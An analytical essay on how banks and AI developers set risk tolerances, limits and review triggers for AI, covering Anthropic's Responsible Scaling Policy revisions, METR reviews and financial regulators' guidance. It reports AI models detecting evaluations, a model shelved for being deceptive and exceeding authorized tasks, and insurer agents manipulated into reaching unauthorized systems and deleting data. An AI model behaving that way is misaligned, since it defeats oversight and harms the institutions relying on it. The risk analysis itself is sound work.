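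The same refund model could fall into several classes. It might draft decisions that a clerk approves before any money moves, which the framework calls human-in-the-loop. It might pay refunds itself while a supervisor watches and can in practice stop it, which is human-on-the-loop. Or it might pay them overnight with nobody watching. A threshold tied to technology or capability would treat all three uses the same.

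Morrison Foerster listed other factors in the framework, including whether the bank can reverse a decision, how much the decision affects customers, how sensitive the data is and how broad the agent's permissions are. A bank may assess each use before launch and again after a material change. That would cover the model that gained authority to make payments, as long as the bank counts new permissions, and not only new software versions, as material changes.

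Human oversight is the easiest of these factors to overstate. If one clerk approves 1,000 refunds in an eight-hour day, each gets about 29 seconds, including the time to open the file. The bank could describe this as human-in-the-loop and put the agent in a safer class, although the clerk can do little except agree. The framework does suggest that the level of human involvement could depend on operating volume, among other things. A bank could test whether the clerk catches errors by adding 50 deliberately wrong refunds to the queue each month and counting how many the clerk approves.

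The framework is less useful for models that the bank doesn't use, because it focuses on banks' own use of AI. It does mention outside agents that interact through a bank's channels, which might include a fraudster's agent. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the agency doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. A board can still use the classification, and would be wise to expect questions based on it.

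### Impact tolerances in the UK

British financial firms already use a threshold tied to consequences. Under rules that the Prudential Regulation Authority (part of the Bank of England) and the FCA published in March 2021, a firm identifies its important business services and sets an *impact tolerance* for each, which is the most disruption to that service the firm could tolerate and always includes a length of time. By 31 March 2025, firms had to be able to stay within their tolerances in "severe but plausible" scenarios.

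An impact tolerance differs from an ordinary risk limit mainly in that it assumes the disruption has already happened. The firm therefore doesn't have to estimate how likely an attack is, which is the estimate a jump in AI capability is most likely to make unreliable.

Suppose the invented bank sets an impact tolerance of four hours for customers' payments. Its engineers rebuild servers one group at a time, and each group takes 90 minutes. In the bank's worst scenario, an attacker disables two groups, so recovery takes three hours. Then AI tools let attackers move through a network faster, and the bank's testers conclude that an attacker could disable four groups before anyone reacts, which would increase the recovery time to six hours.

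The customers still need their money within four hours, so the tolerance remains valid, but the bank can no longer meet it. Its board can pay for faster recovery or decide that six hours is acceptable, and either way it makes the decision before an attack.

Impact tolerances still require judgment about AI, because somebody has to decide which scenarios are plausible. If nobody updates the scenario involving two groups of servers, the bank will keep passing its test. GFMA agreed that firms and authorities need to consider what "severe but plausible" means, but warned against overemphasizing extreme scenarios. It worried that firms would spend money on complex, untested recovery schemes instead of basic defences that still need work. Adding two more groups of servers to a test is a modest change by comparison and wouldn't require new technology.

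Impact tolerances can also miss repeated short outages. If the bank applies its four-hour limit to each outage separately, ten outages of three and a half hours in a year would all be within tolerance, even though customers would have gone 35 hours without payments. Cheaper attacks could produce this pattern. Impact tolerances also deal with disruption, so they are of little help with a refund agent that runs smoothly but pays the wrong people. For that, the bank needs a tolerance set in money over a period, like its £1 million a year.

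### Whether AI needs its own risk appetite

The OCC does not require a separate risk appetite for AI, though a board "may establish" one under the American framework, according to Morrison Foerster. APRA requires institutions to set risk appetite as part of managing AI, but it does not ask for a separate statement either, although its complaint about treating AI as "just another technology" could suggest that boards need one.

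Australian lawyers have read APRA's letter slightly differently. Nixon, Newcomb and colleagues (2026), in *APRA's AI letter*, accepted that the letter's language was technology-agnostic but wrote that "the substance is anything but", because it contains detailed expectations about AI that go beyond the existing standards. MinterEllison's *APRA sharpens expectations on AI governance and risk management* told institutions to treat AI as a specific risk domain, but also to integrate it into their general risk framework. APRA said in the accompanying announcement that it was not proposing additional requirements at this stage.

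The best reason for a separate appetite for AI risk is that risks in different departments can have the same cause. Suppose five business lines run agents on one supplier's model, and each has accepted a possible loss of £100,000 in a day. The bank records one agent under credit risk, another under compliance and the rest under operational risk. If the supplier releases a faulty update, all five agents fail together and the bank loses £500,000 in a day, which nobody approved. The OCC's framework encourages examiners to consider how AI affects several categories of risk, but it specifically does not require a bank to add up its AI risk.

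However, a separate appetite for AI risk can lead to bad decisions. Suppose clerks in another department make mistakes that cost £500,000 a year, and an agent doing the same work would make mistakes that cost £300,000. If the board has set an AI appetite of £200,000, the bank has to keep the clerks and accept the larger loss. GFMA made a related point when it asked the Financial Stability Board to clarify that replacing a process with AI should not automatically imply more risk.

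A separate appetite also requires the bank to decide what counts as AI, which makes it a technology-indexed threshold. Staff would have a reason to say their software isn't AI, and even honest staff would struggle to tell, because suppliers increasingly build AI into ordinary products.

The bank could deal with shared causes more directly by setting a tolerance that no single supplier's failure may cost more than £300,000 in a day, in total across all departments. This would cover the five agents without a definition of AI, as well as five departments that depend on the same ordinary database. Staff would still need to know which products use which supplier's model, so the bank needs an inventory of its AI even if it has no separate risk appetite for AI.

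### Combining the indices

Since each index fails in at least one of the hard cases, a board might do better to use several for different jobs. It could write its tolerance in terms of consequences, set its limits in terms of permissions, and use capability to decide when to review both. For the refund agent, the result might look like this:

- **Tolerance:** wrong refunds cost at most £1 million in a year and £100,000 in a day, whatever the cause.
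- **Limit:** no software pays more than £100,000 a day in refunds without human approval, and all the bank's software together pays no more than that.
- **Review trigger:** any model on sale or free to download can trick a copy of the agent for less than £100 per refund obtained.

The trigger measures the cost of one success because a refund is worth at most £100 to a fraudster. If last year's largest model cost £10 per attempt and succeeded 5% of the time, each refund cost £200 to obtain, and the fraud lost money. A small model with the same success rate at 50p per attempt cuts that cost to £10, so the board reviews the agent's limit even though the best models have not improved. The limit covers the case where a model stays the same but gains authority to make payments. When fraudsters use a model that the bank can't test, neither the trigger nor the limit gives a warning, and the bank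 has to rely on watching its losses against the tolerance.

Adding up the payments of all software matters because a separate cap for each agent doesn't limit the total. Ten departments could each launch an agent that pays £100,000 a day, and the bank would have £1 million a day at stake without anyone exceeding a limit.

The drawback of this arrangement is that the board has to understand three kinds of figure instead of one, and somebody has to keep the calculations that connect them up to date. If a model passes the trigger and the board discusses it but nobody recalculates the limit, the bank's limit is still out of date. A stronger model can also combine permissions in ways that reviewing each one separately would miss, so a review should look at what the agent's permissions allow together.

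When exposure is indirect, the bank may have no agent whose permissions it can restrict, in which case the limits have to apply to its own defences. For software flaws, the tolerance might be four hours without payments, and the limits might cap repair times and the number of internet-facing systems. The trigger might be a downloadable model that can turn a patch into a working attack for $1,000. GLM 5.3 has already done this with Firefox.

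The arrangement is easiest to defend where losses are small and frequent. The bank pays hundreds of refunds a day, so within weeks it can compare its losses with its forecast and correct the limit. But it might go ten years without a serious attack on its payment system and learn little about whether its limits there are right. A developer worried about an incident that kills more than 50 people can't adjust its limits by watching how often such incidents happen. The rarer and worse the harm, the more an organization has to rely on evidence of capability, even though capability doesn't reliably predict how much harm will follow.

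## How AI developers' capability thresholds have worked

Frontier model developers have relied on evidence of capability since September 2023, when Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. Companies write these frameworks voluntarily, although California, New York and the European Union have drawn on them in their AI laws. The frameworks are the longest trial so far of thresholds tied to what AI can do.

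### From a dangerous ability to a required safeguard

A developer first names an ability that could lead to a catastrophe, then tests its new models for it. Once a model has that ability, the developer must have stronger safeguards in place.

One ability covered by Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is significantly helping people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards for this ability include filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and controls on which trusted users may bypass the filters. They also protect the model's weights, the numbers that a thief could use to run the model without any filters.

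Holden Karnofsky helped the evaluator METR develop this approach in 2023 and later led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) described one aim as creating "forcing functions". If a company has declared a model with a certain ability unsafe without certain protections, its staff have an urgent reason to finish those protections.

In May 2025 Anthropic applied the weapons safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, and it did not wait for confirmation. This was a sensible response to an inconclusive test, because unnecessary safeguards take some engineering work and annoy some users, while missing a dangerous capability could lead to many deaths.

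In a bank's terms, a threshold of this kind is a trigger and not a tolerance.

Companies also word the same danger differently. For example, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all track the danger that AI will take over AI research, causing capabilities to rise faster than anyone can test them.

| Framework | AI that replaces researchers | AI that speeds up progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost | Progress doubles, and automation is plausibly a substantial part of the reason |
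| OpenAI, April 2025 | Works as a superhuman research scientist | Produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past |

If AI made a company's models improve two and a half times as fast as before, the company would meet Anthropic's threshold as worded, but it would have only half the speed-up that OpenAI's requires. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether two and a half times is "substantially" faster. OpenAI's framework also has a lower threshold, which a model reaches when it is as useful as giving every researcher a skilled engineer as an assistant.

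The required responses also differ. OpenAI's 2025 text committed the company to halt development at the upper threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic has to pursue a list of safety projects when it reaches its threshold. Anthropic's threshold is lower but its response is milder, so a reader who compared only the thresholds would misjudge which framework is stricter.

### Nine versions in under three years

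Anthropic has revised its policy more openly than most companies have. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic publishes a log of the changes and, for most recent versions, a marked-up comparison with the previous text.

| Version | Tightened or added | Loosened, removed or reworded |
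|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Safeguards for each level of capability, with a pause if they are not ready | |
| 2.0, October 2024 | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Six months between full rounds of tests instead of three; a model that can copy itself and survive unaided now prompts more testing, with no automatic rise in safeguards |
| 2.1, March 2025 | A threshold for help to state weapons programmes | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
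| 2.2, May 2025 | | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals | No more implied promise to pause; the strongest security becomes a recommendation to the whole industry |
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | A reminder that the company may pause at any time | Clearer definition of faster AI research |
| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | The Trust may demand outside review and must approve the reviewers | |
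| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | | Reworded threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | The company must disclose that it has redacted a report | Complete reports go to at least 200 staff instead of everyone with regular clearance; the research threshold changes again |

Five of the nine versions appeared in 2026, within 134 days. On 2 December Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the current one.

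Many of the changes were reasonable fixes. In 2024, for example, Anthropic found that testing every three months led its staff to prioritize frequent tests over good ones. The original policy had also required tests to give warning while a model was still a factor of six below the threshold, measured in computing power adjusted for better training methods. Nobody could predict capabilities that precisely, so the company dropped the figure.

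But Anthropic (2026) also records that the company broke some of these rules before it relaxed them. It finished its latest round of tests three days late, and its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. Lehman Brothers also loosened limits after exceeding them. Anthropic's breaches are easier to excuse because they were small and the company could name the assumption that had failed.

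In version 2.2, on 14 May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard had to protect against. Eight days later, it announced that Claude Opus 4 would be the first model to need that standard. Anthropic explained that the main danger from weapons knowledge was that many people would get round the filters, and that a few employees able to steal the weights added little to it. The argument may well be right, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier, when no model was close to needing the standard.

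Critics have also disputed what counts as a threshold. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of version 2.0, objected that the company's test report on Claude 3 Opus had treated one of the policy's thresholds as only a warning line. One respondent called this a difference in terminology. The same confusion arises when a bank uses "limit" and "tolerance" for the same figure. It matters because staff may cross a warning line with permission.

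### The 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was a restatement because it changed what the company promised. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 removed that language. Anthropic had also planned to protect against theft by hostile states once its models reached a higher level of capability. Version 3.0 recommends that protection to the whole industry, but Anthropic does not promise to provide it alone.

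Anthropic explained that one company cannot keep the world safe by stopping, because if careless developers continued, they would set the pace. The old policy started from strong safeguards, but Williams and Freund pointed out that a footnote let Anthropic lower them if competitors did not match them. The new policy starts from weaker safeguards and promises more if rivals are careful or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

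Anthropic's other reason was that the old policy gave staff an incentive to decide that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, since declaring that it had could lead to expensive safeguards or even a pause. Banks have the same problem, as JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank showed when they changed their risk models.

A company can deal with this incentive by making the consequence milder or by giving the decision to somebody who doesn't bear it. Anthropic mostly did the former. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. In April, the Trust gained the power to demand an outside review, but according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not used that power for the August report.

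Critics saw the rewrite as a broken promise. Karnofsky disagreed. He had always expected the first version to need revision, and he presented the rewrite as a way to fix design flaws. Williams and Freund were negative at first, because without the commitment to pause Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and because other companies may copy the weaker promise without the new reports. They became more positive on closer reading, because they had never thought a pause likely and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They still objected that Anthropic sets its own goals and grades its own progress.

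Their preference for honesty is partly persuasive, since a limit that everyone expects managers to waive is worse than no limit. But a public promise also makes it embarrassing to proceed, and the company gave up that deterrent. The risk reports can replace it only if a bad report would ever stop a release.

### The threshold for automated research

The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research shows how hard it is to define a capability in writing. Anthropic introduced it in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. A model would cross the lower threshold if it could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, and the upper one if it dramatically accelerated AI progress.

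By 10 February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed the lower threshold, and it admitted that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, but published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed the lower threshold. In version 3.4, Anthropic concedes that it may be sensible to add "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with lighter requirements, which would be roughly like the one it removed.

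The surviving threshold was ambiguous too. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean either that capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers get twice as much done. In April Anthropic chose the first meaning. If computing and better methods together used to make training nine times as effective each year, doubling the rate would make it about 81 times as effective in a year (9 × 9).

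In the July version, Anthropic also settled the case where AI accounts for most of the progress but progress is no faster. Suppose models used to gain 10 points a year on some scale, all thanks to human researchers. As easy ideas run out, the human contribution falls to 4 points, but AI contributes 6. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because such a trend might simply continue. In its log of changes, Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

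On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found the declaration in an amended filing for the company's stock-market listing and found no separate announcement. The company based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before the declaration, its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated, with some uncertainty, that this model had not crossed the threshold.

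The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that the company expects as well as one it observes. Counting expected doublings is a good feature because the research behind faster progress is already months old by the time test scores confirm it. But it also makes the decision harder to check, since outsiders would need to see the forecasts.

Anthropic's August risk report had put the acceleration below a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR, an outside evaluator, calculated from the private version that the figure was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where RSI is recursive self-improvement,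 in which AI builds better AI, gives METR's range for the recent speedup as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. That range is too wide to settle whether the true figure is above or below 2.

The public can check even less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. That concern is real, but the redactions mean that everyone else has to trust the two organizations.

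Crossing the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop development. Version 3.4 of its policy requires other measures, including pursuing ambitious security research, keeping and analysing logs of all critical AI development, and testing its models' behaviour more systematically. The company must delay development only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. On 30 November it nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic seems to have been stricter than its written policy. This is reassuring about its managers, but it makes the policy a poor guide to what they will do.

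### How the tests wear out

A test can show that a model lacks an ability only if the model fails it. Suppose a developer has 20 research tasks, and the longest takes an expert eight hours. A model that fails most of them almost certainly can't run a month-long project. Once a model passes all 20, the developer needs harder tasks to find out whether it can run one.

When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6, most of its tests of autonomous work were saturated, meaning that models scored too near the top for the results to be informative. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company based its judgment mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the company's evidence alone, but agreed because of later evidence.

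A survey has some value because people who use a model every day notice weaknesses that tests miss. However, they can judge only what the model does with the tools they have. Opus 4.6 more than doubled its result on a programming task when Anthropic gave it a better scaffold, so sixteen people using the ordinary scaffold could have judged correctly what they saw and still underestimated the model.

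Even a simple technique can change a test result. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had not let models reason step by step or choose the best of several attempts. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). If an attacker can make ten attempts and check which one worked, the relevant figure is 65%, but a test that allows one attempt would measure 10%.

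Models can also detect that they are being tested. In March, METR (2026) warned that this might weaken the results of Anthropic's tests of whether Opus 4.6 behaves as intended. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations the possibilities that such awareness is more common than the company believes and that relevant abilities change suddenly as models grow.

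Since 2024, Anthropic has no longer specified its tests in advance. Staff must instead use the best evidence available at the time to argue that a model is far enough from the threshold. The company said its most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve each one. This approach avoids relying on obsolete tests, but, as with JPMorgan's new risk model, a reassuring result may come from the change in measurement. The only remedy may be an outside reviewer who sees both the old and the new evidence.

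### The tolerance nobody states

In December 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest, with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would have scored 54%, so it was technically possible to close much of the gap.

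The scores should be read with some care because the researchers graded written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it writes. The researchers also work at SaferAI, and their criteria follow a risk framework that one of them, Siméon Campos, helped write, so a company with a different philosophy would score badly. Still, every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and that result doesn't depend much on the weighting. The frameworks use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

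Stelling and colleagues argued that a company that doesn't state a risk tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards. They wanted each company to state the maximum probability and severity of harm it would accept. The company could then set a required level of protection for each level of danger, and use modelling to show that this protection keeps the remaining risk within its tolerance.

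Suppose a developer will accept a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that somebody uses its model to kill more than a thousand people. Its experts think that 20 groups a year would try, and that each would have a 1% chance of success with the model's full help. Without safeguards, the developer should expect 0.2 successful attacks a year. Filters that stop 99% of attempts leave a chance of about 1 in 500, twenty times the tolerance. To meet the tolerance, the filters have to stop 99.95% of attempts, and the developer could not work out that figure without stating a tolerance first.

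The usual objection is that nobody knows the inputs. If the number of groups could be anywhere from 2 to 200, and each one's chance of success anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the filters might need to stop anywhere from 95% to 99.9995% of attempts. A developer could pick inputs that justify whatever it has already built, and the result would look more scientific than it is. The inputs are even less certain for loss of control, where a model itself works against its developers. Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to bound the risk confidently even a few months ahead.

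This objection is a strong reason not to treat the estimates as facts, but a weaker reason not to state a tolerance. A board can decide that a risk of 1 in 10,000 is the most it will accept without knowing whether the company is within that limit. If the experts' range is too wide to tell, the board needs to know that. A company that describes risk only in words hides the uncertainty. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models (those with goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". A reader can't tell whether the company thinks the risk rose by a fifth or by a factor of ten, or how many more such increases it would accept.

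A developer would therefore be sensible to state a probability and a severity for misuse, where researchers can at least study would-be attackers and test filters against them. A numerical tolerance is still worth having for loss of control, but a developer would be unwise to rely on a calculation showing that it meets that tolerance. Capability thresholds remain useful for loss of control because people need much less information to judge that they can't rule out a risk.

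### Measuring risk against competitors

Several companies avoid setting an absolute tolerance by assessing *marginal risk*, the amount their model adds to the risk that other companies' models already pose. This makes some sense, because withholding a model protects few people if criminals can already download another that writes the same attacks.

The baseline, however, moves with each release. Suppose the yearly chance of some catastrophe is 1%, and each developer will release a model only if it raises that chance by no more than a tenth. If the first release adds the full tenth, the chance becomes 1.1%, and the next developer measures its tenth from there. After twelve such releases the chance is about 3.1% (1% × 1.1^12), even though every developer has kept to its rule. Lehman's risk limit grew in much the same way, but one firm made all the increases. Stelling and colleagues warned that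 comparisons with competitors could let standards weaken collectively.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, April 2026) notes that in established risk management, an organization sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it analyses particular risks. If a developer instead judges marginal risk against a baseline that moves with competitors' releases, those competitors in effect set the criteria later. The review, which deliberately proposes no solutions, separates three kinds of problem: those on which scientists disagree, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where companies fail to do what everyone recommends. Marginal risk seems to belong mainly to the second kind, so more research on models won't resolve it.

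Anthropic's policy contains two partial remedies. First, when an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Trust must both approve the risk report, and the company must acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms even if its own contribution is small. Second, the threshold for novel weapons has a fixed baseline: a model meets it if it can replace experts whom a weapons team would need in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The fixed date prevents the gradual rise in the example, although it will look increasingly artificial over time.

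### Whether the thresholds bind

A limit has clearly constrained a company if the company gave up something valuable to stay within it. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, Reuters reported. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks.

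This is good evidence that a safety standard can stop a commercial release. It is weaker evidence about capability thresholds, because the reported problem was the model's behavior rather than its capabilities. OpenAI also lost only weeks, since it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A developer that keeps to its standard through a delay of a few weeks might not do so for a year while competitors pull ahead.

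In October, METR reviewed whether Anthropic's evidence supported the conclusion of its August risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

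A finding of low risk that rests on a model's limited ability is out of date once models improve. The August report covered models up to 15 July, and Anthropic released a much stronger one in November. A bank that read "low risk" in August and did not revisit it would have been relying on an outdated assessment by winter, much like an outdated risk limit.

Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. Both organizations deserve credit for a critical review appearing under those terms. Outsiders would learn more from a reviewer whom the company could not veto, because they would not have to wonder whether it had blocked other reviews.

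The American government has started to ask for such checks. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December, Reuters reported that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The accounting firm EY has published advice for directors, and *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026) recommends more active oversight by boards.

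Anthropic's policy already provides for an outside review about once a year, but the reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures and does not judge the outcome. If the new standards work the same way, an auditor could confirm that a company wrote its risk report on time and sent it to the right people without judging whether the risk was too high. To judge that, the auditor would need a stated tolerance to compare the risk with.

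Some developers would rather have governments set the most important limits. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and for legal limits on autonomous AI research that tighten as models become more capable and independent. Microsoft has commercial reasons to want rules that also bind its competitors. But a common legal limit would meet Anthropic's objection that a company that pauses alone only falls behind, and competitors couldn't change that limit by releasing another model.

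## Which events should force a board to revise

A bank usually learns of a new AI capability from somebody else, often late, whereas an AI developer can test its own model before release and act on the result. The bank therefore has to decide in advance which events will require its board to review its risk tolerance within a set time. These events are called *triggers*. The board may still keep the old figure after the review.

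When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the invented bank had no rule requiring its board to revise its risk tolerance after such an event. Its 30-day repair limit would have stayed in force until the annual review in December, unless a director questioned it sooner.

### What a good trigger needs

Staff have to be able to tell whether an event that forces a revision has happened. "A significant advance in AI" is too vague, because sensible people could disagree for months about whether one had occurred. A better trigger is a published test in which a free model builds a working attack for under $2,000, which staff could confirm in an afternoon.

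A trigger also has to leave time to act. Suppose the bank's staff take two days to notice a new result, the board's risk committee takes seven to meet, and engineers take five to shield the most exposed systems, for a total of 14 days. Sixteen days after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, so the bank would have finished with two days to spare. If the committee discussed AI only at quarterly meetings, the bank would wait about six and a half weeks on average for the next one.

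The board should decide in advance which events will trigger a review, because people argue differently once they know what they might lose from one. A manager who agreed in January that a 5% error rate calls for a review will find it hard to argue in June that 5% is normal.

Each trigger needs a person responsible for reporting the event and a deadline for the review. UBS's risk committee asked for an analysis of the bank's subprime risks and received it only after the crisis had begun. A deadline works better if missing it has an automatic effect. For instance, the refund agent's limit could drop from 1,000 to 200 refunds a day if the committee hasn't finished its review within ten working days.

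People constrained by a limit must not be able to waive the trigger for reviewing it. The head of customer service, who wants more refunds, shouldn't decide whether a rise in the error rate counts. Someone must be able to postpone a review, since the bank's directors may be busy dealing with an outage. The chair of the risk committee could be allowed to postpone it once, in writing, for a week. The bank should also forbid any increase in a limit while its review is open, or managers will learn to use triggers to get looser limits.

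All of these conditions are hard to satisfy at once, because the earliest signs of a new capability are vague and often misleading, while the clearest evidence is a loss that has already happened. A bank will therefore probably want several kinds of trigger.

### A published capability result

The invented bank might write its first trigger like this:

> If a tester on the bank's list reports that a model on sale or free to download can turn a software patch into a working attack for less than $2,000, the head of security tells the chief risk officer within two working days, and the board's risk committee meets within ten.

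GLM 5.3 has since built such attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each, so this trigger would have fired. If the bank had set the threshold at $1,000, its staff could have spent a week arguing over whether an approximate cost met it.

This kind of trigger can give warning before the bank has lost anything, and it is one of the few that cover attackers' models. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from June, similarly recommends that institutions monitor emerging AI capabilities and have a routine for flagging areas that may need a governance review. It leaves each institution to decide what to flag and how soon to act.

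A result can be published weeks after a capability is already in use. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the announcement, and no trigger at an outside bank could have prompted its board to act during that time.

Because tests become outdated, the trigger should also apply when a tester retires a test on the bank's list or reports that the test can no longer measure the strongest models. Otherwise, the bank may wait for a new result that never comes.

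The bank also has to decide whose results count. APRA found that boards relied too much on vendors' presentations and summaries without looking closely enough at risks such as unpredictable behaviour, which is a good reason to include independent testers on the list. But the first news of Mythos Preview came from Anthropic, and a bank that ignored developers would have lost time waiting for confirmation. A sensible rule would be to accept a developer's word that its model is dangerous, but not that it is safe. Developers may exaggerate what their models can do, but a bank that believes them would only carry out one unnecessary review.

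### A change in the organization's own systems

> The risk committee must agree before any software is given the power to pay money, delete data or change access rights without human approval. It must also agree before any increase that would bring the total growth in such a power to more than 25% since its last review. The access system blocks any of these changes that lack the committee's reference number.

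The words "in total" matter in the case of the customer service head who asked for 1,200 refunds a day, then 1,450, then 1,740. The first request is a 20% increase from 1,000 and goes through. The second goes to the committee because it brings the total increase to 45%, even though it is only 21% more than the first.

This trigger has the best timing of any, because the bank decides when the event happens and can hold the review first. Software can also enforce it. APRA found that many institutions had no software barrier to stop staff using AI tools outside approved controls, and relied mainly on written policy or on checks that found the problem afterwards. An access system must also be able to recognize an AI agent in order to block it, and APRA found that identity and access management systems had not yet adjusted to agents.

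Some banks already have most of what this trigger requires. According to the FSB, banks that use agents have begun to record which tools each agent can access, and the more mature banks "certify" an agent for use within defined boundaries. Staff can observe a request to go beyond those boundaries without judging how capable the model is.

Suppliers are the weak point because they can replace the model behind the refund agent without changing the agent's permissions, so the access system won't stop the change. The FSB suggests that contracts require suppliers that control model versions to provide timely information. APRA found that contracts often lagged behind practice, and it saw little evidence of specific terms on model updates or on telling customers about incidents.

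The bank can look for such changes itself. Each night it could give the agent 500 old refund claims, picked at random from an archive where staff know the right answers. At its usual 2% error rate, the agent would get about 10 wrong, and would get 20 or more wrong by chance only about once a year. If an update raised the true rate to 5%, it would get 20 or more wrong on nearly nine nights in ten, so the bank would usually know by the next morning. The test would not detect changes in what fraudsters do, however, because the old claims don't contain new tricks.

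### An incident or near miss

If an agent tries to reach a system outside its permissions, in testing or in use, the monitoring software alerts the chief risk officer the same day, even if the attempt fails. After a third attempt within a year, the risk committee meets within ten working days.

DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case of this kind from the FSB's final report, published on 15 October. A large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to access systems they weren't authorized to use. One agent tried to delete data files.

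Near misses are useful triggers for revision because they are more common than losses. If one attempt in 20 does damage, there is an 86% chance that the first three do none (0.95^3), so a board that revises its risk tolerance after the third attempt would usually do so before the first loss.

In its June draft, the FSB proposed treating relevant anomalies and near misses as triggers to assess controls and refine them where needed, because AI models degrade in a "non-linear" way, so an agent can work well for months and then quickly get much worse. Managers usually refine controls, but a near miss concerns the board when it contradicts the forecast used to set a risk tolerance. If risk staff expected one near miss a year and recorded three in a month, their forecast of losses is probably wrong too.

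People have to report near misses, but a manager whose agent misbehaved has little to gain from a board review. In the bank's version, the monitoring software sends the report, which helps with agents but not when a clerk notices a strange refund, corrects it and says nothing.

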